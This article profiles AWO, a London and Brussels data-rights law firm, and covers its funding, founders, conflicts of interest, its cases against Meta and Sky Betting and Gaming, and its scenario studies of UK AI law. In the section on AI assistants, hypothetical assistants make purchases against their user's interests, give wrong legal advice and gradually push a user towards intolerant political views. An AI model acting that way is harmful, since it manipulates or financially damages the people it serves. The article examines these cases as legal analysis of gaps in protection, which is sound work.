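# AWO: the data-rights law firm and its work on algorithmic accountability

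## What AWO is, who founded it and how it is paid for

AWO is a law firm and policy consultancy with offices in London and Brussels. It specialises in people's rights over data about them. Its lawyers bring court cases and complaints for individuals and campaign groups. Its other staff advise organisations on complying with data protection law and work on technology policy. The founders set AWO up in 2019 and 2020, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a British political consultancy obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge.

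Data rights are the legal rights a person has over information about them, such as seeing it, correcting it and objecting to its use. In the UK, most of these rights come from the UK GDPR, the general data protection law that the country kept from the EU after Brexit and has since amended. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), issues guidance, handles complaints and can fine organisations. People can ask to see the data an organisation holds about them by making a subject access request, which the organisation normally has a month to answer. An automated decision is one made without meaningful human judgment that has legal or similarly serious effects on a person, as when software alone refuses a loan.

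UK law used to allow automated decisions only in narrow circumstances, for instance with the person's explicit consent. Parliament loosened this in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. As Solicitor News explains, an organisation can now rely on the full range of legal grounds, including its own "legitimate interests", if it puts safeguards in place. Tighter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data. Since 19 June 2026 organisations have also had to run a complaints process for people whose data they hold and acknowledge each complaint within 30 days.

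Applying these rights to AI can be awkward. Ravi Naik, AWO's legal director, gave an example in an interview with Carroll and Hendrix (2024) in *Data Rights in the Age of AI*. Google keeps an index, so it can stop a page from appearing when someone searches for a person's name. ChatGPT generates a new answer each time, so if it gets someone's date of birth wrong, there may be no stored entry to correct, and the next answer may differ. Naik thought it "quite unclear" whether a person can demand that the system correct answers it hasn't produced yet.

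### The business model

Luminate, a philanthropic organisation established by the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Pam Omidyar, provided the money to start AWO. According to *Introducing a new data rights agency*, Luminate's post for AWO's public launch, it began talking to the future team two years before the launch, after The Guardian's reports on Cambridge Analytica. Luminate paid for a consultant to lead work on a business model, then made a grant to help the team establish itself. It did not state the size of the grant. AWO spent six months building a client base before its public launch.

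Luminate's reasoning started from the cost of legal disputes. Large technology companies had defended their practices vigorously, and Luminate believed this had produced a patchwork of court rulings, regulation and codes of practice that favoured whoever had the most money. AWO was meant to give the companies' opponents better access to lawyers.

AWO's legal work begins with a person who suspects that an organisation has misused their data. Its lawyers work out how far the law protects that person. They can then bring an individual claim, challenge a government policy in court, or bring a claim over the misuse of many people's data. The consultancy sells compliance advice to organisations and researches policy on subjects such as surveillance, online content rules and the use of data in elections. Luminate wanted non-profits and democratic institutions to be able to afford the advice. It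 also expected the consultancy to raise standards across whole sectors, since a client that changes how it handles data can set an example for others.

Luminate already funded strategic litigation, meaning court cases or formal complaints that aim to change law or practice beyond the individual client. Organisations that do this work usually start from the change they want and look for a case that could bring it about. Luminate wrote that AWO would instead offer "a service directly to people who might feel they have a case". A law firm open to the public can take a sound claim that would set no precedent, which a campaign group has good reason to turn away.

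The contrast Luminate drew between AWO and other organisations was never total, and it has become harder to see. Luminate hoped that ordinary cases would open the way for strategic ones. In the profile AWO supplied for *AWO*, its entry in Chambers' 2025 legal directory, the firm put "strategic challenges" at the centre of its court work and named campaign groups and unions among its clients. An individual's claim can also be strategic, but AWO's description of itself now makes it sound much more like those other organisations. It is not known how many people with small, ordinary claims the firm has taken on.

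AWO's funding since the grant is also only partly clear. Luminate hoped that the model would be "financially sustainable" and that many other firms would copy it, which implies that fees were meant to replace philanthropy. Steady advisory work would presumably help, because litigation is slow and the losing side in an English court often has to pay the winner's costs. AWO's directory entries and Luminate's account do not show how its income divides between claims, advice and grants.

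### When it began

Sources differ on the founding date mainly because they count from different events. The earliest definite date is 30 July 2019, when the founders incorporated a company, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for HNK LEGAL LIMITED (12128355)*. HNK matches the surname initials of three founders, Hayes, Naik and Kind. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, licensed the firm on 8 January 2020, according to its *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)*. The Oxford Internet Institute, where Naik held a fellowship, says he co-founded AWO in January 2020.

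The six quiet months in Luminate's account fit this record if they began when the founders incorporated the company at the end of July 2019. They would then have ended in late January 2020, roughly two years after The Guardian's main reports of March 2018. The most likely sequence is therefore incorporation in mid-2019, a licence in early January 2020 and a public launch soon afterwards.

AWO could have founders who were not lawyers because it is licensed as an alternative business structure (ABS), a type of firm that people outside the legal profession can help to own and manage. An ABS must still put a lawyer in charge of its legal practice and name someone responsible for its finances. At AWO, Naik, a solicitor, held the first role, and Eric Kind, whom Companies House lists as a researcher, held the second. The licence covers conducting litigation and speaking in court, which English law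 reserves to authorised people. Policy research and most consultancy need no licence.

The Solicitors Regulation Authority lists the licensed firm as HNK Litigation Ltd, trading as AWO, but gives the company number of HNK Legal. Companies House's *Company Overview for HNK LITIGATION LIMITED (12303177)* shows a separate HNK Litigation with a different number, incorporated on 7 November 2019. A change of names could explain the mismatch, but this is a guess.

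### The founders and the name

Kind and Ben Hayes were directors of HNK Legal from its first day, and Naik joined them on 7 October 2019, according to Companies House. The three divided the work by background. D&AD's *A.W.O* lists Kind as managing director, Naik as legal director and Hayes as strategy director in its credits for AWO's visual identity.

Naik had acted in the leading case against Cambridge Analytica and in a regulatory complaint about online advertising, and had advised on a human rights assessment of a planned "smart city" development in Toronto. Kind had campaigned against state surveillance. Open Rights Group's *Eric Kind* records that he spent five years as deputy director of the charity Privacy International and then ran Don't Spy On Us, a coalition that sought to reform British surveillance law after Edward Snowden's disclosures. Hayes had worked on data protection in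 humanitarian aid, policing and border control. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) contributor page *Ben Hayes* describes impact assessments and data protection frameworks he produced for the Red Cross, the UN refugee agency and the European Commission.

Mathias Vermeulen brought experience of EU policy to AWO. He had advised Marietje Schaake, a member of the European Parliament, on digital policy, and had worked for the UN's special rapporteur on human rights and counterterrorism. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Mathias Vermeulen* lists him as public policy director when AWO was still "a new data rights agency". The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle data, calls him a co-founder in EDPS's *Mathias Vermeulen*. He was not among the first directors on the company register, but became a director in January 2022. He stepped down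 that July, a month after an Antwerp company named VERMAT became a director. VERMAT is presumably his own company, given its name and address. He may still have helped to found AWO, since a founder need not be a director.

The design studio Accept & Proceed came up with the name, working with the poet Tom Sharp. It shortens the title of Richard Brautigan's 1967 poem "All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace", which imagines computers and nature living together. Readers disagree about whether Brautigan was sincere, and Sharp wanted that ambiguity. He said in Creative Boom's *The UK's first 'data rights agency' has branding inspired by a poem* that the poem captured both good and bad ways of seeing and using data rights. British law firms often go by initials, and the designers explained in PRINT's *Designing Data Rights* that they wanted AWO to fit in with the profession. In the logo,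 the gaps between the letters stand for redacted text.

### Offices and staff

The Transnational Institute (TNI), a research and advocacy organisation with which Hayes has long collaborated, describes AWO as a UK law firm, a European public policy team and an international consultancy. Chambers lists the London office, in Shoreditch, as the headquarters. Carroll and Hendrix listed AWO offices in London, Brussels and Paris in July 2024, as PRINT had earlier. It is unclear whether the Paris office is still open.

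Naik leads the legal practice. *AWO*, the firm's entry in the Legal 500 directory, lists two lawyers who support him. Alex Lawrence-Archer works on government surveillance of online speech and on reform of UK information and AI law. Before joining AWO he was chief operating officer of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK government body. Lucie Audibert acts for EU policymakers and international bodies on AI, surveillance and human rights. Vermeulen, who lives in Belgium, still leads the policy work. Hayes and Kind stayed on as directors of HNK Legal, though their current day-to-day roles are less clear.

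For a few weeks in July and August 2025, AWO also looked for clients in Australia. In almost daily posts on Bluesky, AWO (2025) offered Australian organisations a free 30-minute "Data Privacy Health Check", briefings for boards and help with data systems in child protection. Its posts from September to early November were instead about its newsletter, a privacy conference, directory listings and a vacancy for a senior manager to lead the sale and delivery of compliance services. The vacancy suggests that AWO wanted more compliance work generally. The Australian campaign looks like a trial, and the later posts show no sign that it led to a lasting practice.

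### Clients on several sides

AWO's publicly known clients vary widely. Most of the public information about them comes from directory profiles written by the firm or its lawyers, who chose which clients to include and how to describe them.

| Type of client | Examples | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign groups | Big Brother Watch; Just Treatment | Facial recognition; a court challenge to NHS England's policy on patients opting out of data sharing |
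| Workers' organisations | Worker Info Exchange; UNISON; the Trades Union Congress | Workers' data rights, including in the gig economy |
| Companies | An unnamed "major internet browser provider" | Ways to measure whether adverts work while collecting less personal data |
| Regulators | The ICO | Data protection risks when companies use machine learning to comply with the Online Safety Act |
| Arts organisations | Serpentine Gallery | Rules for the data behind an AI choir |

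AWO also names Google, Meta and the gambling company Sky Bet among its opponents. It therefore sues some technology companies while advising at least one other, and it advises the regulator that its own clients may complain to.

English professional rules do not forbid this in general. Under the Solicitors Regulation Authority's code of conduct, a firm must decline to act if its duties to two clients conflict in the same matter or a related one, apart from two narrow exceptions that require the clients' written consent. A firm also cannot take one client's case against another if it holds confidential information about the other client that matters to the case, unless that other client agrees in writing or there is no real risk of disclosure.

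Suing Meta while advising a browser company on an unrelated product passes both tests. The ICO is a harder case because it can go from decision-maker to opponent. If it rejects a complaint AWO has made about a company, and AWO's client challenges that rejection in court, the ICO becomes the defendant. AWO could hardly act in such a case if it concerned the same use of machine learning on which AWO had advised the ICO. Even if the case concerned a related subject, AWO might know some of the ICO's unpublished thinking.

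Large firms manage this risk by keeping teams apart. That is harder for a specialist practice whose staff each do several kinds of work. According to his Chambers profile, Lawrence-Archer works across all of AWO's practice areas. The profile lists the browser company alongside the firm's major court cases, and also mentions unions that need help answering complex subject access requests. AWO thus acts both for people who want to see their data and for organisations that must decide how much to hand over. A firm can argue for a broad reading of the right of access in one case and a cautious reading in another without breaking conflict rules, provided the matters are unrelated, but a campaigner might still wonder which reading it prefers.

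The code for firms applies to the licensed body. If AWO's consultancy is part of a separate, unlicensed company, much of that code would not apply to it directly, although the solicitors who work there keep their personal duties. Both HNK companies file under the same general industry code for business support services, so the company register does not show which company the consultancy belongs to.

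There is still a reasonable case for combining litigation with advisory work. Luminate saw it as a strength, since a team that did both could show that it is possible to draw the limits of the law in ways that protect data rights. AWO has also been open about it, naming the ICO as a client in the same profile that advertises its cases against Google and Meta. The arrangement is lawful if AWO checks each new matter properly. However, outsiders cannot see those checks, and they matter most in its work for the ICO, because people who bring complaints need to trust both their lawyer and the regulator.

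## Court cases and complaints that enforce data rights

A data-rights case typically starts with a subject access request. Once people can see what an organisation holds about them, they can object to how it uses the data, complain to the ICO, or both. If neither works, they can sue. People don't have to follow this order, but the early steps cost little and produce evidence for the later ones.

### What each step costs

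An access request is normally free. The usual one-month deadline can be extended to three months if the request is complex. An incomplete answer is harder to deal with than a late one, because the person often can't tell what is missing, and it may take a court case to make the organisation search again. In September 2022 the retail tycoon Mike Ashley, who was represented by other lawyers, asked the UK tax authority for data from an enquiry into his tax return. The High Court ruled on his case more than two years later, in *Michael Ashley v The Commissioners for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs* (2025).

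Objecting is also free, and so is complaining to the ICO, but the regulator can be slow and has no power to award compensation. After the campaign group Clean Up Gambling complained about Sky Betting and Gaming, the ICO took more than two years to issue a reprimand, according to Vixio's *Sky Bet Sanctioned Over Invisible Cookies* (2024). The ICO's *Action taken against Sky Betting and Gaming for using cookies without consent* (2024) covers less than two months in early 2023, all of it after the complaint. In those weeks the company shared visitors' data with advertising firms before the visitors could accept or refuse cookies. The ICO found no evidence that the company had deliberately misused data to target vulnerable gamblers.

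Going to court is the expensive step, mainly because claimants risk having to pay the other side's costs. Naik told the Law Gazette that the low point of his career was having to warn people with very good cases that the costs could ruin them. Compensation is often small by comparison, and it may become harder to get. As of October 2026, the UK Supreme Court had not yet ruled in *Michael Farley and 431 others (Respondents) v Paymaster (1836) Limited* (2026) on whether harm must reach a threshold of seriousness before anyone can claim damages under data protection law. In that case, police officers are suing a pensions administrator that posted their benefit statements to old addresses.

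### Naik's cases before AWO

Naik's two best-known early cases ran into trouble at different steps. Both began while he was at another law firm.

In 2017 David Carroll, an American academic, asked Cambridge Analytica for the data it held on him. The company sent only part of it, including scores for his likely political views. Carroll complained to the ICO and then sued, with Naik as his solicitor. The ICO ordered SCL Elections, a company in the same group, to hand over the rest. SCL refused, pleaded guilty to a criminal offence in January 2019 and paid a £15,000 fine. By then the group had become insolvent, and Carroll never got the full data. But the ICO had confirmed that a person living abroad could use UK law to demand data from a British company.

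The advertising complaint, which Naik helped to bring in September 2018, concerned real-time bidding. When someone opens a web page, software sends details about them to many companies, which bid within a fraction of a second to show them an advert. Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group and the academic Michael Veale complained to the ICO that nobody could keep control of data spread so widely. In a 2019 report, the ICO agreed that the industry had serious problems, but it closed the complaint in 2020 without ordering any company to change. When Killock and Veale challenged this, a tribunal ruled that it could make the ICO deal with a complaint but could not reopen the outcome. In a separate case in 2023, the Court of Appeal held that the ICO does not have to decide whether each complaint is justified. A complaint to the ICO, though free, can therefore end without an answer, and the complainant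 may then have to sue the company.

### O'Carroll v Meta

Tanya O'Carroll, a technology campaigner, sued Meta in the High Court in November 2022, with AWO as her solicitors. According to Monckton Chambers' *Gerry Facenna KC leading on claim against Facebook over ‘surveillance advertising’* (2022), she wanted to establish that people can use Facebook and other social media while opting out of profiling and targeted adverts.

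O'Carroll relied on Article 21 of the UK GDPR, the right to object. When someone objects to a use of data that an organisation justifies by its own interests, the organisation can normally continue if it has compelling reasons that outweigh the person's interests. But if someone objects to direct marketing, the organisation must always stop the marketing and any related profiling. The case therefore depended on whether the adverts in a Facebook feed are direct marketing, which UK law defines as advertising or marketing material "directed to particular individuals".

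Meta argued that its targeted adverts are not direct marketing, because advertisers on its platforms can only target groups of at least 100 people. That limit applies to advertisers, but Meta itself still uses data about each user to pick the adverts for that user's feed. In *O'Carroll v Meta*, the ICO explains that it intervened to help the court with the meaning of direct marketing. It supported O'Carroll's side. Its public position, set out in its *Statement on O'Carroll vs Meta* (2025), is that targeted online advertising is direct marketing and that organisations must give users a clear way to opt out.

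O'Carroll and Meta settled in March 2025, just before the trial. Meta agreed to stop using her data to target adverts at her, which Naik said was effectively everything she had asked for.

The settlement binds only Meta and O'Carroll, so other users who object to Meta's adverts cannot rely on it. The case set no legal precedent, because no judge decided who was right. Alex Lawrence-Archer, who also worked on the case at AWO, acknowledged this to Computer Weekly. A press report carried in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta agrees to stop personalised ads for campaigner* suggested that the case would set a precedent for millions of users. Meta still denies that its adverts are direct marketing.

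Naik thought the ICO's intervention might matter more than the settlement. If Meta refuses someone else's objection, that person can complain to the ICO for free, and Naik thought it reasonable to assume that the ICO would uphold the complaint. The ICO probably would, but whether it would then force Meta to act is less certain, given what happened to the advertising complaint. A court could also disagree with the ICO about the law.

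Meta responded that nobody could require a business to give away its services for free. The legal blog Information Rights and Wrongs noted at the time that Meta was also considering a paid subscription for UK users. Meta announced one in September 2025, from £2.99 a month. Users can pay to see no adverts, or continue for free and agree to personalised ones. Meta had already introduced a similar choice in the EU, so the settlement was at most one reason for the change. The subscription falls short of what O'Carroll wanted for everyone, because she can use Facebook without targeted adverts for free, while Meta charges other people to avoid them. Under the UK GDPR, people can normally exercise their right to object for free, and her trial might have clarified how that fits with a subscription.

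### The gambler's claim against Sky Betting and Gaming

AWO's other major case did reach judgment. The claimant, anonymised as RTM, was a problem gambler who lost large sums with Sky Betting and Gaming (SBG). He learned how SBG had used his data by sending access requests to gambling operators and other companies, according to Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling*. Naik argued that SBG had combined records of RTM's behaviour into new "data points", such as his favourite time of day to gamble and whether he was a "high value" customer.

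RTM claimed that SBG's profiling and marketing had made him gamble and lose more than he otherwise would have. AWO instructed the barristers for the five-day High Court trial, as 11KBW's *Significant Judgment on Consent in Data Protection/Privacy* confirms, and for the appeal. Legal time limits restricted the claim to the period from 2017 to about the start of 2019, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025).

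SBG needed consent to place cookies on RTM's devices and to send him marketing emails. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026), he clicked "accept and close" on a cookie banner when he activated his account in April 2017. SBG's records showed that he opted in to marketing that July. In April 2018, shortly before the GDPR took effect, SBG made customers scroll through new terms and a privacy notice and tick boxes to accept them. RTM ticked the boxes, but said he could not remember doing so and that, if he had, it would have been to make the text go away.

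In January 2025 Mrs Justice Collins Rice ruled that this was not valid consent. She considered what RTM had understood and wanted, whether he had made an autonomous choice, and the quality of SBG's evidence. Under her approach, someone who ticks a box without reading the text can still consent, because ignoring the text may be a free choice. RTM's addiction had damaged his ability to make that choice. SBG's improved 2018 process made consent probable for customers in general, but she held that it could not prove RTM's consent. She said it might be "a fine balance". Computer Weekly reported that Naik called the ruling "an unalloyed victory".

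The Court of Appeal overturned it in April 2026, allowing SBG's appeal on all five grounds. Lord Justice Warby held that the test for consent is objective. A company must show that the person did something that signalled agreement, such as ticking a box, and that the agreement was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. A court decides this from what the two sides communicated and the general relationship between them. Neither the person's state of mind nor an addiction matters.

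Warby was mainly concerned that no company could ever be sure it was complying with the High Court's test. A customer might have an addiction that the company could not discover, or might be clicking because a blackmailer had told them to. The same problem would arise well beyond gambling, for instance for sellers of alcohol. He accepted that stricter rules might protect problem gamblers, but thought Parliament should make them.

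The High Court had also decided the case on an argument about autonomy that RTM never made. He had argued that the cookie banner gave him no way to refuse, and that he had opted out of marketing and never opted back in. The judge developed the autonomy argument herself, so SBG had little chance to answer it, and the Court of Appeal found this unfair.

Warby's concern about hidden vulnerability applies most strongly to companies that know little about their customers, whereas a gambling company can see when, how often and how much each customer bets. SBG and the ICO proposed a compromise, under which a customer's vulnerability would matter if the company knew or ought to have known about it. RTM's lawyers did not adopt this argument and the court rejected it, partly because it would require a judge to investigate the minds of both sides. But Warby suggested that, even with consent, it might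 be unfair to use someone's data if the company knew, or should have known, that they could not choose freely. That argument has not been properly tested, and it may be the best one for future claimants in RTM's position.

On 28 September 2026 the Supreme Court gave RTM permission to appeal on some of his grounds, according to its case listing, *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026). The listed issues include whether consent has a subjective element and two questions about how the Court of Appeal handled the case, but the listing does not show which grounds the court accepted. RTM's other complaints, including that SBG's privacy notices were unclear about its purposes, also remain undecided. The High Court had postponed the question of compensation until after its ruling on liability, so it did not decide how much, if anything, SBG should pay him.

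### Workers and facial recognition

AWO's achievements for workers are harder to judge. Its client Worker Info Exchange helps gig workers to obtain and understand their data. The group's best-known victories came in April 2023, when an Amsterdam appeal court ordered Uber and the taxi app Ola to tell drivers more about automated decisions that affected them. Anton Ekker, a Dutch lawyer, ran those cases, so they are weak evidence of AWO's own record. The results of AWO's work for UNISON and the Trades Union Congress are also unclear. Some of that work may never have become public, since a union can use an access request to settle a dispute with an employer without going to court.

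In July 2022, Big Brother Watch complained to the ICO about facial recognition at Southern Co-op, a supermarket chain. Some of its shops used cameras from the company Facewatch to compare customers' faces with a watchlist of suspected offenders. AWO's directory profile lists work for Big Brother Watch, which was probably this complaint. The ICO found that Facewatch had broken data protection law in several ways, but took no further action after the company made changes. It also accepted that preventing crime was a legitimate reason to use the technology. The complaint therefore improved how Facewatch handled data, but didn't stop shops from scanning faces, as Big Brother Watch had wanted it to.

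### Strengths and limits of strategic litigation

Critics can fault this kind of litigation for being slow. O'Carroll waited more than two years for a settlement. RTM's claim concerns events that began in 2017, and he was still fighting over consent in late 2026. Meanwhile, a company can keep using the same methods on everyone else. Claimants also cannot easily combine their cases. In *Lloyd v Google* in 2021, the Supreme Court blocked a claim on behalf of about four million iPhone users because it did not show what harm each of them had suffered. AWO acted for the Open Rights Group, which intervened in the case.

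Companies can also avoid a precedent by settling with the person who sues. A campaigner might prefer to refuse the offer and get a ruling, but a solicitor must act in the client's best interests, and English costs rules can penalise a claimant who rejects a good offer and then does no better at trial. A strong case is therefore especially likely to settle, since the company has most to lose from a judgment.

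O'Carroll replied that her settlement was individual but its "ramifications extend far beyond me". She seems to be partly right, because her case led the ICO to set out its view of targeted advertising in public, and anyone can now cite that view in a complaint without hiring a lawyer. RTM also wanted to draw attention to how gambling companies use data, and his access requests and the trial made details of SBG's profiling public. These benefits don't depend on winning in court, but they do require a regulator or journalists to take an interest.

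The RTM case also shows that a precedent can hurt the people it was meant to help. The Court of Appeal had described consent as objective in a 2019 employment case, but without hearing full argument on the point, so lawyers could still argue that a vulnerable person's click might not count. The 2026 judgment ruled out most such arguments in England and Wales, and only the Supreme Court or Parliament can change that. A settlement would have left the question open. By going to trial, O'Carroll would also have risked a ruling for Meta that left other users worse off than they are now.

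Litigation has therefore worked best for AWO when it prompted the ICO to take a position that other people could use. This success is fragile because the ICO can decline to enforce its own view, and AWO's later research found that redress is often impractical for people who have to pursue it alone. The Supreme Court could make data rights easier or harder to enforce. If it restores a subjective element to consent, companies in many industries besides gambling will have to consider more carefully whom they ask for consent. If it sets a threshold of seriousness in the pensions case, many people with small claims will have no realistic reason to sue.

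## Testing whether UK law protects people from AI harms

In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research institute that works on data and AI, commissioned AWO to imagine realistic situations in which AI harms someone and work out how, if at all, UK law would protect that person. This was quicker than testing the law through a court case, which is limited to one client's facts and often comes years after the harm.

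A government policy paper of March 2023 prompted the work. It proposed that existing regulators apply five principles in their own sectors, including fairness and "contestability and redress", at first without any legal duty to do so. It did not propose a general AI law or an AI regulator. Naik later explained the choice of method to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in a session recorded in *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025). Ada had asked how to regulate AI in the UK. Naik thought nobody would read a general report on that, so AWO examined how the law would apply to hypothetical cases.

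### Five questions and three scenarios

In the first scenario, an employer uses AI to manage shifts. In the second, a lender assessing a mortgage application uses AI to analyse the applicant's biometric data (measurements of the body, such as the face or voice). In the third, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a chatbot to advise people applying for benefits. AWO asked the same five questions about each. The ratings below come from the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023).

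| Question | Shift management | Mortgage assessment | Benefits chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there legal duties in advance? | Limited | Medium | Low |
| Would a regulator enforce them and prevent the harm? | Unlikely | Medium | Very unlikely |
| Could the person discover and prove the harm? | Low to medium | Poor | Poor |
| Is there a legal right to redress? | Medium | Good | Medium |
| Is it practical to use that right? | Impractical | Practical | Practical |

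Mortgage applicants have the best protection on paper. The lender is subject to the UK GDPR, the Equality Act and the rules of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial services. AWO thought these rules together might bar a lender from using the tool as described. It also expected the FCA to enforce them better than a general regulator would, because the FCA covers one sector and has strong powers. Consumer bodies can bring it "super-complaints" about problems that affect many customers.

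If the lender uses the tool anyway, a rejected applicant can rely on all three sets of rules. They can do so without going to court, because the Financial Ombudsman Service resolves disputes between customers and financial firms for free. But the applicant may never complain, because a refusal gives them little reason to suspect that software misjudged their face or voice. AWO found that even their rights to information under the UK GDPR would probably not reveal how the system had reached its result.

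The ombudsman helps with only one of the two problems in AWO's third question, the lack of evidence. Naik told the committee that the ombudsman can find out a lot about how a firm made a decision. Applicants therefore don't need to have all the evidence when they complain. They do need to suspect that something went wrong, though, and the ombudsman can't help people who never complain.

The worker's position is almost the reverse. Workers can see their rota, and employment law entitles employees to a pay statement, which may help to show that something is wrong. But no free ombudsman covers the problem, so a worker would have to bring a civil claim for a breach of the UK GDPR or go to an employment tribunal. A tribunal claim depends on having the right employment status or on showing discrimination linked to a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. Someone who keeps their job but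 whose software-made rota gets worse may have no claim. Naik told the committee that suing a private organisation can cost a seven-figure sum.

For the chatbot, the main weakness comes before any harm occurs. AWO concluded that data protection law would probably not stop the DWP from using the chatbot, and that nobody monitored whether departments followed the government's non-binding AI guidance. Claimants could appeal against a benefits decision or use the DWP's voluntary compensation scheme, and then go to the Parliamentary Ombudsman. But the scheme might not cover all losses from bad advice, such as debts a person ran up while waiting for money.

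In the employment scenario, preventing harm depends on the ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which enforces equality law. In the benefits scenario, it depends on the ICO alone, which takes a light-touch approach to public bodies. AWO thought it unrealistic to expect either regulator to protect people reliably, because they "do not have sufficient powers, resources, or sources of information". It added that they had not always used the powers they did have. The ICO's handling of the online advertising complaint suggests that more funding would not necessarily lead them to use those powers.

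Regulators have since confirmed part of this. In February 2026, they told the same parliamentary committee that they needed more money and closer cooperation to deal with AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. At least 13 UK regulators have some responsibility for AI.

Ada used AWO's findings in 18 recommendations to the government. The one closest to AWO's results was a pilot "AI ombudsman". It would help people in sectors with no free way to resolve complaints, and it would tell regulators what harms people were reporting. This service would help the worker more than the mortgage applicant, who already has an ombudsman and mainly lacks information. Ada also recommended stronger rights to learn the reasons for individual decisions.

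### The rule on automated decisions

AWO had already studied the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, a proposed law that would affect all three scenarios. It published its analysis in September 2022 and updated it in March 2023. The Bill was meant to make data protection law less burdensome for businesses.

At the time, Article 22 of the UK GDPR banned organisations from using software alone to make a significant decision about someone unless the decision was necessary for a contract with them, authorised by another law, or made with their explicit consent. The Bill would have removed the ban for many decisions and required safeguards instead, such as a way to contest the result.

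The Bill would also have made it easier to refuse a subject access request. Organisations could already refuse requests that were "manifestly unfounded". The Bill would have changed this test to "vexatious or excessive", which critics expected organisations to interpret more broadly. Legal Action Group, a charity that publishes on access to justice, cited AWO's estimate that people might wait up to 20 months to resolve even basic breaches of their rights. That is a long time for someone who needs the data to decide whether to complain about anything else.

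The Bill lapsed when Parliament broke up for the 2024 general election. The new government brought back much of it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, including the change to automated decisions but not the easier test for refusing requests. AWO's 20-month estimate therefore doesn't apply directly to the current law.

Under the looser rule now in force, an organisation that lets software alone make a significant decision about a person must give them information about it and let them put their case, ask for a human to intervene, and contest the result. If the decision relies on sensitive information, the organisation also needs either the person's explicit consent, or both a substantial public interest and a contract or law that makes the decision necessary or permits it.

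These stricter limits may not cover AWO's mortgage scenario. Biometric data count as sensitive in themselves only when an organisation uses them to identify someone. A lender that analysed an applicant's voice to judge how honest they sounded might need only the ordinary safeguards. Ada and other organisations, including AWO's clients Big Brother Watch and Worker Info Exchange, raised a similar concern with MPs while the 2025 Act was still a Bill. In their letter, *Data Use and Access Bill* (Marcus, Chaggar, Coldicutt and colleagues, 2025), they warned that organisations could automate decisions based on people's accents, postcodes or apparent emotions.

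They objected more broadly that the change puts the burden on the individual. An organisation previously had to find an exception before it automated a decision, but now it can go ahead and the person affected has to notice and object. They also argued that people would lose the choice of whether to be subject to such decisions. This is only partly right, because the old contract exception, which a lender might have relied on to automate loan decisions, didn't require the person's consent to automation. The change matters most where an organisation has neither a contract that requires automation nor the person's consent.

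The Ada Lovelace Institute cited AWO's scenario work when it proposed amendments to the Bill. Its briefing for MPs, *Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025), argued that people received only general information about how a system worked, which was not enough for a legal challenge. The institute wanted organisations to explain which parts of someone's data had probably influenced the decision, or what difference in the data would have led to a better result. Such an explanation would have helped the mortgage applicant with the hardest of AWO's five questions, but Parliament did not include the requirement in the Act.

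### AI assistants

AWO and Ada used the scenario method again in *The Regulation of Delegation*, Ada's December 2025 study of advanced AI assistants. These assistants are conversational systems built on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. They adapt to each user and take on human-like roles, such as adviser or companion. Lawrence-Archer and Lucie Audibert analysed the law of England and Wales for AWO.

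Ada's Julia Smakman described the four scenarios and the main findings in *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* (Smakman, 2025). In the first scenario, a mental wellbeing assistant seems sensitive to a user's feelings but misses signs that their health is getting worse. In the second, a personal assistant makes purchases and investments that are not in its user's interests. In the third, an assistant linked to a legal advice centre gives people wrong information about housing or benefits claims. In the fourth, an AI companion discusses politics with a user and gradually moves them towards more intolerant views.

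No UK law deals specifically with these assistants, so protection depends on general laws and the rules of particular sectors. Some of the strongest rules apply only if a product meets a legal definition. For example, the wellbeing assistant would count as a medical device only if it was intended for a medical purpose. A company that markets it as "emotional support" will probably avoid those rules, even if seriously ill people use it as they would a medical product.

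A user who wants to sue also needs evidence. The UK GDPR entitles them to general information about how a company uses their data, but not to an explanation of how the assistant worked in their case. They may have a transcript of the conversation, but it won't show why the assistant answered as it did or whether the developer could have prevented that answer.

Many claims also require proof that the developer fell below a standard of care, the level of caution the law expects. Courts have had a long time to decide what they expect of human solicitors, but it is much less clear whether a developer is at fault when its assistant invents a legal rule, since even a careful developer may be unable to prevent every such error. Judges could settle this gradually, as they have for earlier technologies, but only if people bring cases, and the missing evidence and high costs make that less likely.

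A user's trust in the assistant can also weaken their claim. Someone who relies on it heavily may not notice a mistake, and a court may expect them to have tried to limit their losses. Some harms are hard to fit into any existing claim, especially emotional harm and influence over a person's opinions. The companion scenario is the hardest, because the user may be happy with their new views. A right to redress is of little use to someone who doesn't think they have been harmed, so only a regulator or new rules for developers could address this.

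Reports of the study differed in how strongly they stated its conclusion. MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025) quoted the phrase "no meaningful protection", while the law firm Wiggin's *Advanced AI Assistants* quoted a passage that called protection "insufficient". The milder wording matches the findings better, because AWO found that several laws applied to the scenarios but were a poor fit for them.

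### How much the scenarios can prove

The two studies used only seven scenarios, all hypothetical. A single realistic scenario is enough to show that a gap in the law exists, but the studies can't show how many people it affects or how often the law works well. The ratings are lawyers' judgments, and another lawyer might reasonably call a "medium" protection good.

Ada wrote that it asked AWO to consider the three situations in 2023, and it designed the four scenarios in 2025 itself. It picked the later ones because they were realistic and involved either vulnerable users or effects on society. That is a sensible way to look for serious problems, but it makes a bad result more likely than picking AI uses at random would. Ada had also argued for stronger AI regulation before it commissioned the work. The studies therefore shouldn't be treated as a survey of how UK law performs, though none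 of this makes AWO's reading of the law wrong, and other lawyers can check it.

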